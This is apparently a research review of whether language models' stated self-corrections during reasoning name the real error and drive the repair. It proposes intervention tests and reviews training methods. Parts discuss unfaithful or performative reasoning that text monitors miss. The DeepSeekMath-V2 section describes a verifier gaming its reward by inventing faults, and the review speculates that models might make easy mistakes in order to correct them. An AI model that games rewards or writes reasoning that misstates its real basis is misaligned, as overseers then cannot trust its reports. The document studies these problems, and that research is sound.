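Xiong and colleagues avoid one of these problems by scoring what the model writes together with what it concludes. They insert a reasoning step that misstates a multiple-choice question, for instance by moving each option to the next letter. A model passes if it explicitly rejects the step and keeps its conclusion, or accepts the step and changes its conclusion to match. A model that silently ignores the step fails, even if its answer is right. On graduate-level science questions, the six models' average pass rates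 ranged from 46% to 58%. The models usually did better when the inserted step was worded as a revision of earlier work. With shifted letters, for example, the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation passed 61% of the time when the step looked like a revision and 42% when it looked like ordinary reasoning. The score combines rejections with acceptances, so it can't show whether false revisions mislead models more easily.

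The differences between these rules are easiest to see on a single continuation. Suppose that an experimenter plants 12 × 8 = 108 in the pen trace, and the model writes, "So 96 − 15 = 81 pens remain, which makes 9 sets," with no comment on the change. This would count as:

- a faithful recovery under the annotation rules of Yee and colleagues, because the model states the correct value
- an explicit correction for Phan and colleagues, because the thinking reaches the right answer
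- a self-correction under Jia and Mu's main instructions, and a bypass for their annotators
- a failure on the principle that Xiong and colleagues use, because the model neither rejects the step nor follows it

This report calls it a silent correction. A rate of "explicit correction" is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for what counts as explicit, and differences of 20 or 30 percentage points between studies may be due more to different rules than to different models.

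### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A planted 108 is usually a number the model would not have written. After reading "12 × 8 =", the model probably still predicts 96, so it has the correct result available when the wrong one follows. If the model produces 108 by itself, it must have given that number some real probability, and it may also have misunderstood something that will affect later steps. Natural errors should therefore be harder to recover from, as the much lower recovery rates in the study by Phan and colleagues suggest.

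The choice of problems adds to the gap. Yee et al. and Jia and Mu planted errors only in correct solutions, so the model had already shown that it could solve the problem. Natural errors are more common on problems the model finds difficult, where a second attempt is also less likely to succeed. Tsui compared the same errors in a model's own reply and in the user's message, but most of those errors were also planted.

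Natural errors also tend to differ in kind from planted ones. Yee and colleagues labelled 200 GPT-4 solutions that contained incorrect reasoning and kept 74 after removing ambiguous questions and similar cases. In seven of these, the model made a calculation error and carried it forward, and in six more it tried to skip steps in a way that resembled its unfaithful recoveries. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors occur naturally. Such errors do occur, but the other 61 solutions had different faults, and planted arithmetic slips reveal little about how models handle a misread question or a bad plan.

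Who wrote the surrounding trace seems to matter less. Xiong and colleagues inserted their false steps into the tested model's own traces and into other models' traces. On the science questions, average pass rates were 0.4 to 3.5 points higher with the model's own traces. In both cases, however, the tested model had not written the inserted step.

Planted errors simulate well some real situations in which a model is given a false step it didn't write. Jia and Mu mention wrong tool outputs, misleading documents and reasoning passed on by another AI system.

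### The step that the correction names

The clearest acknowledgements in these studies identify the error by its content. In an example from Jia and Mu, the planted step says that a girl buys 7 more apples, and the model replies, "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7." A reader can match both numbers to a step. Yee and colleagues give "I'm sorry, that's not correct" as an example of explicitly identifying an error, though it doesn't specify which step is wrong.

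A diagnosis that blames the wrong step could still count as an explicit correction under several of these rules. Suppose that after the planted 108 the model blames the subtraction, as in the earlier pen example, and recalculates everything. The subtraction was not at fault, but the model has commented on an error, replaced the wrong number and reached the right answer. Jia and Mu's annotators had to decide whether the continuation showed that the model had seen the planted error, and this case could be argued either way. They could also accept a continuation that only rejected the option favoured by the planted step, even if it didn't say where the reasoning went wrong.

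Checking the named step against the planted one would take little extra work. For each continuation, an annotator would record whether the model announced an error, which step or value it named, and whether that matched the planted error. In the example above, the entry would be "announced, subtraction, no match", and the final answer would be marked correct.

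## Whether the stated diagnosis causes the revision

Researchers can check whether a diagnosis is accurate by comparing the step it names with the planted one. Judging whether it is faithful requires knowing what the model would have done if the error or the diagnosis had been different.

Models often notice a problem but don't then revise effectively. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which encode an answer in pictures, sounds and the arrangement of characters. They looked for conflicts, where a model recognised that a clue did not fit its current answer. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of traces with a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. These figures are hard to interpret for some hosted models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed only about 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3,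 so it may have made revisions that it did not show.

When a revision does follow, the announcement may have prompted it, or the same internal computation may have produced both.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much a single step affects the answer. They treat each sentence as a step, cut the trace right after it and append "The final result is". They then measure the probability the model assigns to *y*\*, the answer it gave after its full trace, whether or not that answer was right. Next they shift the numbers in the step by 1 to 3 and measure the probability again. They make both measurements twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered.

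If *s* is the original step and *s*′ the altered one, the score is:

- Necessity = P(*y*\* | intact context, *s*) − P(*y*\* | intact context, *s*′)
- Sufficiency = P(*y*\* | altered context, *s*) − P(*y*\* | altered context, *s*′)
- True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|Necessity| + |Sufficiency|)

Necessity is high if the model's answer depends on the step even when the rest of the text supports that answer. Sufficiency is high if the step can lead the model to the answer after the earlier text has become unreliable. The absolute values count influence in either direction, since a mistaken step can pull the model away from its answer.

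Suppose that the pen trace is correct and the model adds, "Let me check: 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9." With invented probabilities, the score might come out like this:

| Earlier steps | P(9), original check | P(9), altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. When the steps are intact, the check looks almost useless because the answer is already in the text. The second row shows that the model can rely on the check when the steps are not intact. If the differences had been 0.002 and 0.004, the score would have been 0.003, and Zhao and colleagues would have called the step "decorative", their label for scores of 0.005 or less.

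When Kimi-K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, worked on MATH problems, over 30% of its steps were decorative by that threshold. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 when a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 solved competition problems.

Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute", tries to calculate the value more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. These low scores are unsurprising because a check that confirms an existing answer has little room to change it.

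The scores pick out steps that matter for the answer. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and asked for an answer, accuracy stayed close to its original level. Deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly.

### Steering a model to use its own check

More troubling, a model can give a wrong answer despite a correct self-check. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps, left a correct self-check in place, and kept the cases where the model still answered incorrectly. They then changed the model's activations to try to make it use the check.

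To do so, they averaged the activations at the ends of steps with very high scores, did the same for steps with a score of zero, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations of the ignored check, at the best-performing layer, led to the right answer in about 51% of cases, so the model could sometimes be pushed into using the correct information already in the text.

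The direction seems to control how much a model relies on a step, whether or not the step is correct. In a separate test, the researchers added the direction to wrong steps in cases where a model had still answered correctly. On one set of competition problems, this made 55.0% of the R1 distillation's right answers wrong, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same size. Steering a model towards a mistaken self-diagnosis could presumably have a similar effect.

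Subtracting the direction to make a model disregard a wrong step gave less clear results. On another set of problems, this corrected 91.2% of a small Nemotron model's wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 76.5%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the wrong step in any way. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a different internal signal that predicts wrong answers but does not improve the reasoning when edited.

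### What a low score leaves open

A step can score low because the model has other ways to reach the answer. The altered context corrupts the earlier steps but leaves the question unchanged, so the pen problem still mentions twelve boxes of 8. A model that can work out the answer directly from the question needs neither the earlier steps nor the check. Also, because the score averages over both contexts, a step that makes no difference when altered in the intact context cannot score above 0.5, however much it matters in the altered context.

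A step can also score low because the model detected an error in it. If a model ignores "12 × 8 = 98" because it is wrong, its answer stays the same, as it would if the model had never used the step. Phan and colleagues found many right answers after planted arithmetic errors, and those errors would look decorative on this measure. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples has this problem. They changed a 1 to a 4 and altered several exponents in a trigonometric check, and the model's confidence moved by less than one part in a hundred billion. The altered algebra is false, so a competent model has good reason to ignore it.

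When the measurement is taken matters more for self-diagnoses. A remark like "Wait, that can't be right" affects the answer mainly through what the model writes next, but the score is based on an answer given immediately after the remark, before the model has recalculated anything. The remark could lead the model to fully correct its error and still score close to zero.

The alterations are also numerical. "I got the subtraction wrong" contains no numbers, so Zhao and colleagues would delete it instead of altering it. Deleting it tests whether the remark has an effect, but not whether naming subtraction does. In "12 × 8 is 96, not 98", they would change the numbers, but the remark would still point to the multiplication. The score therefore cannot establish whether the named location had any effect. For common-sense questions, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the steps in words, and a similar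 procedure could change the named location.

Experiments that let the model continue writing avoid the timing problem. Chen and colleagues replaced steps with incompatible ones and had the model regenerate everything after them. On a scale where 1 means the replacement consistently ruins a successful solution, the steps averaged 0.41. After the researchers pruned the less necessary steps, the average rose to 0.88. These figures come from only ten questions, but they suggest that the original traces contained many dispensable steps.

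Text that a model has abandoned can still affect what it does next, so a model that writes "that was wrong" may still be influenced by what it just rejected. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that deleting a failed line of reasoning and letting the model continue without it raised accuracy by roughly 8% to 14%. Replacing the failed attempt with a short summary helped less. In the rebus experiments, Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning after a model had detected a conflict. The models then kept their wrong answers less often, but the rate of correct repairs rose only modestly.

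### Whether doubt in the text matches doubt inside the model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ask whether a model has already settled on an answer while its text still appears to be working towards one. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

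- **Answer probe:** a probe trained to predict the final answer reads the activations so far. It can draw on every token up to that point, which turned out to be essential. On R1's MMLU traces it was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a probe that read one token at a time.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the trace and make the model choose an option immediately.
- **Text monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which option the model has settled on, if any. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself.

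Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning *performative* if the first two methods can predict the answer long before the monitor can. They measure this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace. A value near zero means the answer becomes predictable from the text about as fast as it does with the other method.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
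|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easier questions, both models' answers were predictable early, before the text reached them. In one case, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

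The monitor also marked *inflection points*, where the model backtracked, expressed a sudden realization or reconsidered earlier reasoning. If these were only a habit of style, they should be about as common when the model is confident as when it is not. Boppana and colleagues therefore separated out the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of 522 traces for R1 and 124 of 514 for GPT-OSS. The table gives inflection points per step.

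| Type | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Sudden realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as common per step in the less confident traces. The abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but the confident traces still contained about one every 50 steps for R1 and one every 19 for GPT-OSS. The confident and less confident traces also came from different questions. A hard question may lower the model's confidence and make it write "wait" more often, even if its doubt at a given moment didn't prompt that particular remark.

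A closer link would require inflection points to occur near changes in the probe's reading, and sometimes they do. On a question about what a line of Python code outputs, the probe's reading indicated an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's reading changed.

But Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent step-level relationship in timing between inflection points and shifts in the probability of the leading answer. They counted a shift when that probability changed by 20% between consecutive steps, and looked for inflection points within the next ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this was not true on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, inflection points sometimes seemed to come before shifts, and the results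 changed with the size of the window and the threshold.

The probe also tracks the final answer rather than the model's assessment of any particular step. A model could correct 12 × 8 from 98 to 96 and still be most likely to choose the same multiple-choice option, so the probe's reading might not change.

These more favourable results do not conflict with the low True-Thinking Scores. Boppana and colleagues examine whether expressions of doubt reflect the model's internal state, while Zhao and colleagues examine whether a sentence affects the answer. A model may write "wait" because it is uncertain and then give the same answer it would have given without writing it. The two studies also used different tasks, and neither tested whether the step a model identifies as wrong is the one that made it revise.

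### Three tests for a self-diagnosis

Testing whether the stated diagnosis causes the revision requires changing the error and the diagnosis separately. We propose three interventions for doing this. Existing experiments come close to each one, but none of those discussed here combines a controlled change with a score for where the model says the error is.

The first two interventions use three versions of the pen trace:

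| Version | Multiplication | Subtraction | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 15 = 83 | 83 ÷ 9 = 9.22 |
| Error removed | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 ÷ 9 = 9 |
| Error moved | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 83 | 83 ÷ 9 = 9.22 |

An experimenter cuts each version after the division and lets the model continue many times.

**Remove the error.** The measure is how much more often the model announces an error when there is one:

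Remove = P(announces an error | error present) − P(announces an error | error removed)

If the model announces an error in 80% of continuations from the original trace and 10% from the corrected one, the difference is 0.70, so most of its announcements depend on the error. If the rates are 80% and 75%, the model would have made nearly all of its announcements without the error, and most of those it makes after the corrected trace are phantom errors. The experimenter must carry the correction through to the end of the trace, because changing 98 to 96 and leaving 83 in place would create the moved error instead.

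Kou and colleagues came close to this test by comparing pairs of faulty and clean beginnings. But they counted the word "wait" rather than statements that there was an error, and they altered only the text immediately before the point where they looked for the word.

**Move the error.** In the original and moved versions, the subtraction gives 83 and the division gives 9.22, so the visible symptom is the same. Only the origin differs. The measure is whether the model's blame moves with it:

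Move = P(blames subtraction | error in subtraction) − P(blames subtraction | error in multiplication)

A model that blames the subtraction 75% of the time in the moved version and 10% of the time in the original scores 0.65. A model scores zero if it blames the subtraction 60% of the time in both versions. The second model may habitually blame subtractions, or it may pick the step just before an odd quotient. Its diagnosis is accurate in most continuations of the moved version, but only because the error happens to be in the step it tends to blame. Continuations that name no step should be counted as cases where the model did not blame the subtraction. If they were excluded, a change in how often the model reports errors could look like a change in where it locates them.

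Jia and Mu varied where they planted errors, but they did not score which step the model blamed. They also cut each solution immediately after the planted error, so a model that always blamed the latest step would have been right every time. In the pen versions, the division comes after both possible origins, so a model that always blamed the latest step would be wrong.

**Replace the stated location.** Here the original error stays where it is, and the experimenter changes only the diagnosis. One continuation begins "Wait, I got the multiplication wrong" and the other "Wait, I got the subtraction wrong." The measure is whether the repair follows the words:

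Replace = P(corrects 98 | text blames multiplication) − P(corrects 98 | text blames subtraction)

Suppose the model corrects 98 in 90% of continuations after the true diagnosis and in 30% after the false one. The difference of 60 percentage points would show that the diagnosis's wording strongly affects the repair. In this case, the false diagnosis often leads the model to recalculate a subtraction that was already correct. Checking only the final answer could miss this, because rounding 9.22 down also gives 9.

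A difference near zero has at least two explanations. The model may recalculate everything whenever it writes that it made a mistake, or it may already have identified the faulty multiplication and write, "Actually, the subtraction is fine, but 12 × 8 is 96." The continuations can help distinguish these cases, because a model that goes straight to the multiplication after a false diagnosis has information about the error that the diagnosis did not supply. A third beginning, "Wait, I made a mistake", would show whether giving the true location helps more than only announcing a mistake, and whether giving a false one hurts.

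*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the location to matter. In its formal model, a reflection names an invalid step, not necessarily the first one, which helps by narrowing the search for a correct solution. If real models used their diagnoses this way, Replace should be large.

The evidence so far is indirect. Tyen and colleagues simulated an error finder that gave the true location some of the time and a false one otherwise. For most tasks, PaLM 2's gains exceeded its losses once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. But they never stated the location in the model's prompt. In the retry experiment with Nemotron, Wang and colleagues put step numbers in the prompt, but they told the model to solve the problem again from scratch and use the numbers only to decide what to distrust. They also never supplied deliberately false numbers.

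*Reflective Confidence* (2025) reports that when a model's confidence dropped, restarting from its last sentence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.7%, and prompting it to reflect worked better still. This suggests that a written reflection can help more than another attempt alone. The paper included no false reflections for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a reflection has to be correct to help.

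A model may state an error before correcting it without the statement causing the correction. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the trained models never corrected an error without first stating that there was one. The statement may have been necessary for the correction, or training may have taught the models to write the two in that order. Deleting the statement and letting the model continue would help distinguish these possibilities.

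The three measures are most informative together, because the same self-diagnosis can pass one test and fail another:

| Remove | Move | Replace | What it would mean in the pen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model responds to the error, blames the step that contains it, and relies on that statement in the repair. |
| High | High | Near zero | The model blames the right step, but would make the same repair whatever the text said. |
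| High | Near zero | High | The model responds to the error but blames a step by habit, and then repairs the step it named. |
| High | Near zero | Near zero | The model responds to the error and blames a step by habit, but its repair does not depend on the blame. |
| Near zero | Near zero | Either | The model announces errors whether or not there are any. |

A diagnosis can still be faithful when Replace gives a near-zero result. In the second row, the statement may correctly report what led to the revision without contributing to it, much as a driver can say why she is braking without the words slowing the car. The third row poses the greatest risk to the answer, because the model detects a real problem and then acts on its own wrong diagnosis.

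## How training shapes what models say about their errors

Training can teach a model to announce and repair errors without teaching it to diagnose them correctly. The usual method, outcome reward, gives an attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of what the trace says about errors. Some newer methods train models to identify the faulty step, but their developers have mostly measured whether the models solve more problems.

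### What a reward for the final answer reinforces

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how outcome reward affects the steps of a trace. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward across those attempts. Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

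Suppose a group consists of four continuations of the faulty pen trace, in which 12 × 8 = 98:

| What the model writes next | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the multiplication and repairs it | 9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Blames the subtraction and recalculates everything | 9 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Blames the subtraction and changes nothing | 9.22 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Makes no remark | 9.22 | 0 | −0.5 |

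The first two continuations get the same advantage, although the second identifies a correct step as the error. Training therefore reinforces this false diagnosis along with the correct arithmetic that follows.

The third continuation opens with the same false sentence, but in this case training makes that sentence less likely. Over many attempts, outcome reward favours true diagnoses only to the extent that they lead to right answers more often than false ones do. If the model repairs only the step it has blamed, true diagnoses succeed more often and training will tend to favour them. If it recalculates everything regardless of which step it blamed, true and false diagnoses succeed equally often, and the reward doesn't make the model better at locating errors. The model may also keep reporting phantom errors after training, since most reflections don't change the answer.

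On very hard problems, outcome reward may have no effect. When Yang and colleagues began training on a set of olympiad-level problems, over 80% of the groups of sampled answers contained no right answer. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so training does not reinforce even a perfect diagnosis followed by a failed repair.

### Mistakes followed by immediate corrections

An older approach puts corrections directly into the training text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on school-style word problems that a program had written and solved. The typical mistake on these problems is to start computing a quantity before computing a value it depends on, such as the number of sets before the number of pens remaining. At the start of each solution sentence, the program had a fixed probability of inserting such a false start, followed by a special token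 meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

Inserting false starts into the training text at a rate of 0.5 raised accuracy on problems longer than any in training from 78% to 94%, without increasing the amount of text. The models still made few false starts of their own. At an insertion rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

These models learned to correct errors without learning to diagnose them. The "go back" token always refers to the words just before it and doesn't identify the faulty step or the cause. A model trained this way never has to trace an implausible result, such as a fraction of a set, back to a multiplication two steps earlier.

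A simpler way of inserting errors worked nearly as well as the carefully designed one, even though some of the inserted steps were not errors. The program took a correct solution and inserted a randomly chosen later step as the supposed mistake. Some steps can come in either order, so some of the inserted steps were valid, but the training text corrected them anyway.

Ye and colleagues also found that detection was much easier to add than correction. They trained a few extra parameters on top of a model trained only on correct solutions. The resulting detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. Rewriting a sentence whenever the detector flagged an error raised the model's accuracy from 78% to only 80%.

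### Naming a step to return to

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models to say where they went wrong. The models can continue, finish or backtrack, and when they backtrack they have to name an earlier step and give a reason. During training, the models themselves explore different continuations, including wrong ones. A program checks these and, for each branch that fails, supplies the correct step to return to and the reason.

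The paper's clearest test is a maze-like graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position. A legal move can lead to a dead end several moves later, so an error often becomes apparent well after the model makes it. A small model trained only on successful paths solved 3.8% of these graphs, while one trained with backtracking solved 76.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of correct targets, because the first model had no training in backtracking.

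Beresnev and colleagues did measure where the model backtracks to. They call a backtrack "perfect" if it returns to the last good step, just before the error began. On the graphs, 47.7% of backtracks were perfect, compared with 23.2% for the model trained only on successful paths. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, the figures were 14.4% and 2.9%. The share of Blocksworld problems solved rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, a gain of 21 points, though the abstract gives 13.

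On small Sudoku puzzles, the method raised the solve rate from 65% to 82%. Tripling the training on failed branches further improved where the model backtracked, but usually lowered the solve rate.

Beresnev and colleagues graded the step a model named when it backtracked, but not whether its stated reason for backtracking was true. A model could return to the right step, misstate what was wrong with the branch it had left, and still get the top grade.

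### Replacing the first wrong step

In InT, short for intervention training, a model compares its own failed attempt with a reference solution, names the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model made 32 new attempts at each problem from several starting points:

| The model continues from | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
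|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the named error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Those steps and the faulty step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Deleting the step the model named made almost no difference, whereas cutting traces at the true first mistake had helped PaLM 2. The problems here are far harder, so the model may have repeated its mistake, or it may have named the wrong step. Nearly all the gain came from the replacement, and most of that gain depended on the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a replacement could still contain other information from the reference solution.

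The training data included a replacement if at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer. A replacement can pass this filter even if the model misidentified where the error was. Suppose the model identifies the subtraction as the error in the pen trace and replaces it with "96 − 15 = 81". The continuation reaches the right answer of 9 sets, so the replacement passes, although the trace still contains the actual error, 12 × 8 = 98. The model would then train on that faulty line as part of a good example.

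The training text consists of the steps before the named error, followed by the replacement step. It leaves out the faulty step and the model's analysis of it. This teaches the model to write a better step in the first place, but gives it no practice in saying what went wrong.

After InT and a round of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's score on 40 olympiad problems rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Most of that gain was possible without InT, since reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 23.5%. Averaged over four test sets, the original model scored 25.1, compared with 32.0 after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9 with InT added. The published averages show a larger gain from InT because they include the training problems. Yang and colleagues evaluated the replacements by whether they led to right answers, so their results don't show how often the model had correctly identified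 the first error.

### Checking whether the reported fault exists

A reward for judging solutions can be as indifferent to the diagnosis as a reward for solving them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts had scored the proof *s* and the verifier gave it *s*′, the verifier's reward was

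1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Shao and colleagues realised that a verifier could earn full reward when grading a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. For example, if a proof deserves 0.5 because of a gap in its third step, a verifier that gives 0.5 but lists an error in the second step, which is sound, still earns full reward.

To address this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on verifier reports that experts had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The verifier's explanations improved by this measure, with their average grade rising from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores for the proofs did not change. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final grades, so the verifier may partly have learned to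 write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly.

They applied the same idea to the model that writes the proofs. It had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. In the new training, it had to follow each proof with an analysis of its own work. If both parts are in the required format, the reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

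Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. With the best or worst grade in each case, the rewards are:

| Proof | The model's analysis of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Calls it sound | 1.00 |
| Sound | Invents a fatal flaw | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Identifies the real flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Gives the right score but invents the flaw | 0 |
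| Fatally flawed | Calls it sound | 0 |

Without the factor *m*, the invented flaw in the fourth row would earn 0.24, the same as the real flaw. This is the only method discussed here that rewards a model for describing its own faults truthfully.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, recognised the same problem but did not measure it. They had a language model produce training data for verifiers that judge each step of a solution. In one version, the model critiques its own verification, and the prompt lists four kinds of mistake to look for:

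- missing a real error
- marking a sound step as wrong
- labelling a step correctly but explaining it wrongly or incompletely
- reaching a verdict that doesn't match the judgements of the steps

DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch the third kind. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often it occurred, and their most successful method does nothing to remove it. The model verifies each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides the label of every step. The program then randomly picks one verification whose labels all match the vote and keeps its explanations unchanged. When the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves, they agreed with the voted labels on 89% of them, compared with 76% for a single verification, but these figures don't cover the explanations.

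A verifier's explanations seem to have been useful in training. A model trained with rewards from a verifier that explained its judgements averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for a model trained with a verifier that gave only labels. It is unclear whether the explanations had to be true to have this effect.

A model rewarded partly for the share of its steps marked correct learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Similarly, a reward for accurate self-diagnosis could presumably encourage a model to make easy mistakes and then correct them.

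### From finished solutions to a trace in progress

A model that gets better at checking finished solutions does not necessarily get better at diagnosing errors in its own. Shao and colleagues start each round of training the proof writer from the verifier's weights. They don't say whether the model that overrated its own proofs started this way. If it did, it already had the skill to check them and failed to apply it. Tsui's results also suggest this, since models without reasoning training often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message.

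Rewarding the self-analysis directly seems to work for completed proofs. When the trained model used its own scores to pick the best of its 32 attempts at each problem, its choices were clearly better than the average attempt. Its proofs also improved when it revised them up to seven times using its own analyses. In both cases, however, the verifier from the same project judged the proofs. Shao and colleagues add that the model "typically identifies the genuine issues" in proofs it can't complete, but they give no count.

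The reward covers only the final proof and the analysis attached to it, so a remark like "wait, I made a mistake" in the middle of a trace affects the reward only through the proof that results. A false diagnosis that leads to a sound proof and an honest analysis would earn the full reward, as it does in the pen example. Practice in writing accurate analyses might still make these earlier remarks more accurate, but Shao and colleagues did not test this.

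The backtracking experiments are closer to what is needed, because Beresnev and colleagues trained the model to locate errors, and graded the locations it gave, while it was still working. But they used small models on puzzles where a program can check every move, and they say the behaviour may not transfer to ordinary text. To test whether learning to analyse finished proofs carries over to the diagnoses a model makes while thinking, researchers could move an error and check whether the model's thinking blames the new location, both before and after that training.

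## Detecting that something is wrong without knowing what

When a model attributes an error to the subtraction but the multiplication was wrong, it may have no information about the error, or it may have detected that something was wrong and guessed where. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for other signs of detection, such as patterns in the model's activations or answers that change without comment. Psychologists have made similar comparisons in people, who sometimes react to errors they do not report.

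### A signal that predicts wrong answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues trained a probe, a formula that turns a model's activations into a probability that its final answer is wrong. They had the model attempt 100 problems from MATH-500 and fitted the probe to the activations at the last token of each reasoning trace. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

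On 200 new problems, the AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without reasoning training. The other four models tested on new problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85, with the highest score from a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. Its AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-3B's errors was 0.67.

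The probe can't show that a model has information about where its error is. It was trained only on whether the final answer was wrong, so it gives one number for the whole trace. On the pen trace, it could at best indicate that 9.22 is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the multiplication or the subtraction.

The probe may be detecting difficulty rather than errors. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a probe for difficulty would also score well. When Yuan and colleagues applied the probe after only the first step of each trace, the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full trace on the same problems. Many traces presumably contain no error that early, and difficulty is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that the model "knows" from the first step whether it will succeed. A classifier that used only the words of the first step reached 0.59, which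 they take as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But that classifier had no access to the question, while the model's activations reflect both the question and the step.

To control for difficulty, the researchers had models attempt 50 problems five times each and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They report that wrong attempts scored 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations higher, but their table lists 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69 for the four models. The effect for Qwen2.5-14B was close to zero, at 0.13.

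For the R1 distillation, the only reasoning model in the study, wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones, by 0.30 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 14 problems with mixed results were too few to show an effect. That may be right, but Qwen2.5-7B had only 13 and showed an effect of 0.63. Either way, the study provides no evidence that, in a reasoning model, the probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

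The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve answers, in four ways:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction while the model writes | 6 points lower to 3 higher, depending on strength | 0 to 4 points higher |
| Choose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% right (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% right (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
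| Ask the model to try again | 3 points lower if it always retries, 1 higher if it retries only wrong answers | The same |
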